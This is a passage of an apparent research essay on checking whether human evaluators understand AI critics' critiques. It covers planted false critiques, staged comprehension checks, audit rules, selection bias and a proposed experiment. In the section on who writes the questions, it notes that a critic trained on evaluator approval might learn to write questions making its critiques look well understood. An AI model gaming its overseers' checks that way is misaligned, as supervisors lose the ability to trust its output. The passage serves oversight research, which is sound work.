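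Planting errors also reduces trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends it for people who oversee AI agents, and suggests that those who miss errors could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. It also warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse it to judge performance. Evaluators should at least know that their supervisor plants critiques, though not which ones. Planting also makes the critic look worse than it is. If 5% of its critiques are false and the supervisor plants an equal number of false ones, evaluators will see about twice as many false critiques as the critic produces, and may start to reject true ones.

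### One session in order

Suppose the supervisor has chosen the critique of the 100 predictors for a full test. Daniel doesn't know this when he starts.

1. He reads the analysis without the critique and says whether the 3% can be trusted, and why. According to research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises, people rely on an AI too much less often if they decide before seeing its advice. The first verdict also shows what he could see for himself.
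2. He reads the critique beside the analysis for as long as he likes. The supervisor adds no prompts, because they might teach him what the test is supposed to measure.
3. The critique leaves his screen, and he does other work for 20 minutes. The delay makes it harder to answer from the wording, though less so with a critique this short.
4. He predicts what error rate the original procedure will report if someone shuffles the labels, and gives a one-line reason. This comes before the other checks so that nothing in them can help him.
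5. He judges the chest-scan study. The supervisor picks at random between the flawed version, with four scans from each patient, and a sound version with one scan from each. An evaluator who always gives the same answer will be wrong about half the time over many sessions.
6. He explains the flaw aloud for two minutes, without the critique or a chatbot, and answers a follow-up question. Teach-back comes last of the three because explaining the flaw might help him answer the other questions. The supervisor scores this first attempt and corrects nothing yet.
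7. He gives his final verdict on the critique and the 3%, using whatever he has worked out. Only then does the supervisor run the shuffled analysis and discuss the answers with him.

The first verdict is also useful when the critique is deliberately false. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish a reviewer who defers to an automated aid from one who has lost the skill to check. An evaluator who judges the variance analysis correctly but changes their mind after reading the critique has probably deferred to it, while one who was wrong from the start may need to learn more statistics.

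The three checks might take eight to ten minutes, so four sessions a day would take over half an hour. Answering the questions may improve Daniel's final verdict, so his tested verdicts are probably better than his untested ones. Planted critiques in the rest of his queue show how he behaves there.

### What to do with the verdict

If Daniel accepts the critique but fails the checks, the supervisor should not reverse his verdict, because the critique is true and he was right to accept it. But his agreement adds little to the critic's output, so the supervisor should not count it as independent confirmation and should ask a second evaluator.

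With the illustrative figures, and assuming an even chance at the start that the evaluator understood the critique, three passes would be enough to count the verdict as his own. After two passes, the supervisor would ask another question, and after one or none, would bring in a second evaluator. The supervisor should set these rules before seeing any results, or he will be tempted to excuse failures by evaluators whose verdicts look right.

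Teaching Daniel afterwards doesn't make the verdict he has already given more reliable. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors judge what people understood when they approved a piece of work, not what they learned while preparing for the audit. A single critical gap fails the audit and pauses any release that depends on the work until the people responsible have fixed the problem. But a failure must not lead to discipline or a worse performance review. Similarly, Daniel would have more reason to admit confusion if a failed check led to a lesson and another attempt with new questions.

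A supervisor also has to decide how many sessions to run. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, nine random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The calculation assumes that every failure is genuine, which is more reasonable for their long oral examinations than for short questions. At the illustrative pass rate of 85%, an evaluator who understood every critique would still fail at least one of nine questions 77% of the time. The supervisor should therefore judge evaluators by their failure rate rather than by a single failure.

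### Who writes and marks the questions

A critic that writes questions about its own critiques will build its mistakes into the answer key, just as it would when marking explanations. A critic whose training rewards evaluators' approval might also learn to write questions that make its critiques look well understood. Having a second model write the questions removes some of these problems, but the two models may share mistaken beliefs. The answers should come from running the code where possible, and otherwise from a person who has checked the analysis independently.

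The people involved can have conflicts of interest too. A company that sells a critic benefits if evaluators agree with the critic and seem to know why. Bodkin and colleagues propose using outside auditors, excluding anyone who worked on or supervised the contribution, and rotating auditors between teams. Auditors could use AI to prepare, but would have to ask the questions and grade the answers from their own understanding.

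These rules are expensive to follow because they require hiring experts who could have judged the AI's output themselves. If such experts were plentiful, a developer would have less use for critiques. It therefore makes sense to run full tests on only a sample of verdicts and use the results to decide how far to trust the rest.

A language model could do some of the marking under strict rules. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests how well AI judges machine learning research, contains such rules for deciding whether a critique has found a planted flaw. A single point in the critique has to identify the element that changed, what it changed to and why that is a flaw. The marker may not give credit if the suggested fix would recreate the flaw. Daniel's earlier explanation would fail because it named the selection step and the misuse of the labels but gave no mechanism.

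*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted eight defects in an AI's plan and data analysis and counted a defect as caught only if the catch could be tied to words the participant had written. A supervisor who similarly had to point to Daniel's exact words would be less likely to read Ruth's understanding into his fluent answer.

### Leaks, practice and selection

One question can give away the answer to another. The full version of the shuffling question describes the corrected procedure, which is the repair Daniel is supposed to supply in teach-back, so the session omits that description. If the supervisor plans to plant a false critique of the variance analysis, the supervisor should also keep that analysis out of the transfer questions.

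Evaluators will gradually learn the test. At the airport, officers noticed more of the planted images over the four years. By the end, so many officers scored near the top that reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images, up from 93 at the start. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when average detection approaches 90%. Questions about critiques could stop measuring understanding sooner, because one evaluator can tell another that the shuffled labels still give 3%. New cases help, and so do unplanned follow-up questions, which Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to ask when an answer sounds rehearsed.

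Some evaluators may learn only to reject more critiques. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, reviewers who let their false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, with no increase in skill. An evaluator's success with planted critiques is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the supervisor also knows how often that evaluator rejects true ones.

Keeping only the verdicts of people who pass also skews the data toward critiques that are easier to understand. Suppose that 60 of 100 critiques concern facts and 40 concern mechanisms, and that evaluators pass the checks on 90% of the critiques about facts and 40% of those about mechanisms. The supervisor would keep 54 verdicts on facts and 16 on mechanisms, so the share about mechanisms would fall from 40% to 23%. A model trained on these verdicts would get the least guidance about the flaws that people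 find hardest to understand. Sending failed cases to a second evaluator avoids much of this, though it takes more work than discarding them.

A pass also holds only for a limited time and a limited range of subjects. Gan and Gan point out that US nuclear reactor operators take an operating test every year. An evaluator who passed a test on data analysis last year might need a new one now, and a separate one before judging legal arguments.

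### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no study seems to have scored how well evaluators understood AI critiques and compared those scores with the accuracy of the evaluators' verdicts. *EduPanel* planted errors but did not test comprehension. Baer and colleagues note that most earlier research on whether correct explanations matter to users focused on trust.

Carro and colleagues came close to including a transfer question. In one of their experiments, people read a debate on one claim and then judged a related claim that the debate had not covered. For example, after a debate on whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, they judged whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), so they may have been guessing. They did not give a final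 verdict on the debated claim, so the experiment can't show whether people who transferred the idea judged that claim better.

A comprehension test may not be worth the effort, because confidence ratings already help identify reliable verdicts. In the same study, judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Asking for a confidence rating takes seconds, so a comprehension test would have to identify reliable verdicts better than the ratings do.

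An experiment to settle the matter could use AI data analyses with code that researchers can rerun to learn which critiques are true. Each evaluator would judge 40 analyses, half with true critiques and half with false ones, giving a verdict before reading the critique and another at the end, with a confidence rating. For a random half of the critiques, the evaluator would also complete the prediction, transfer and teach-back checks before the final verdict. Comparing verdicts with and without these checks would show whether taking the test changes them.

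The main question is whether evaluators judge critiques more accurately when they understand them. Researchers would need to compare verdicts from the same evaluator, because people who understand more critiques may also know more statistics. They would also need to compare different evaluators on the same critique, because some critiques are easier than others. They should keep results for true and false critiques separate, because understanding a critique might make people more likely to accept it, whether it is true or false.

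Even a clear relationship would not show that understanding caused the better verdicts. To test that, the researchers could randomly choose some evaluators for each critique and give them a short lesson that explains the relevant mechanism without revealing whether the critique is true. If the lesson raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, they would need about 290 verdicts with the lesson and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would actually need more, because verdicts by the same person or on the same critique tend to be similar.

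In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes a fact-checking design that could serve as the test's final stage. People practise with or without an AI, then everyone judges new claims without AI one to two weeks later. For critiques, this would show whether evaluators who understood a flaw can later find it unaided. Trattner also warns that excluding people who fail attention checks can change what an experiment measures, so the researchers should report results for everyone assigned to each group.

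If evaluators who pass the checks reject more false critiques without rejecting more true ones, supervisors could use the checks to decide which verdicts to trust. If those evaluators accept more true critiques but just as many false ones, the checks would measure understanding without protecting against a mistaken critic, and supervisors would still need planted critiques. If confidence ratings identify accurate verdicts as well as the checks do, most of the questions would be useful only for teaching.
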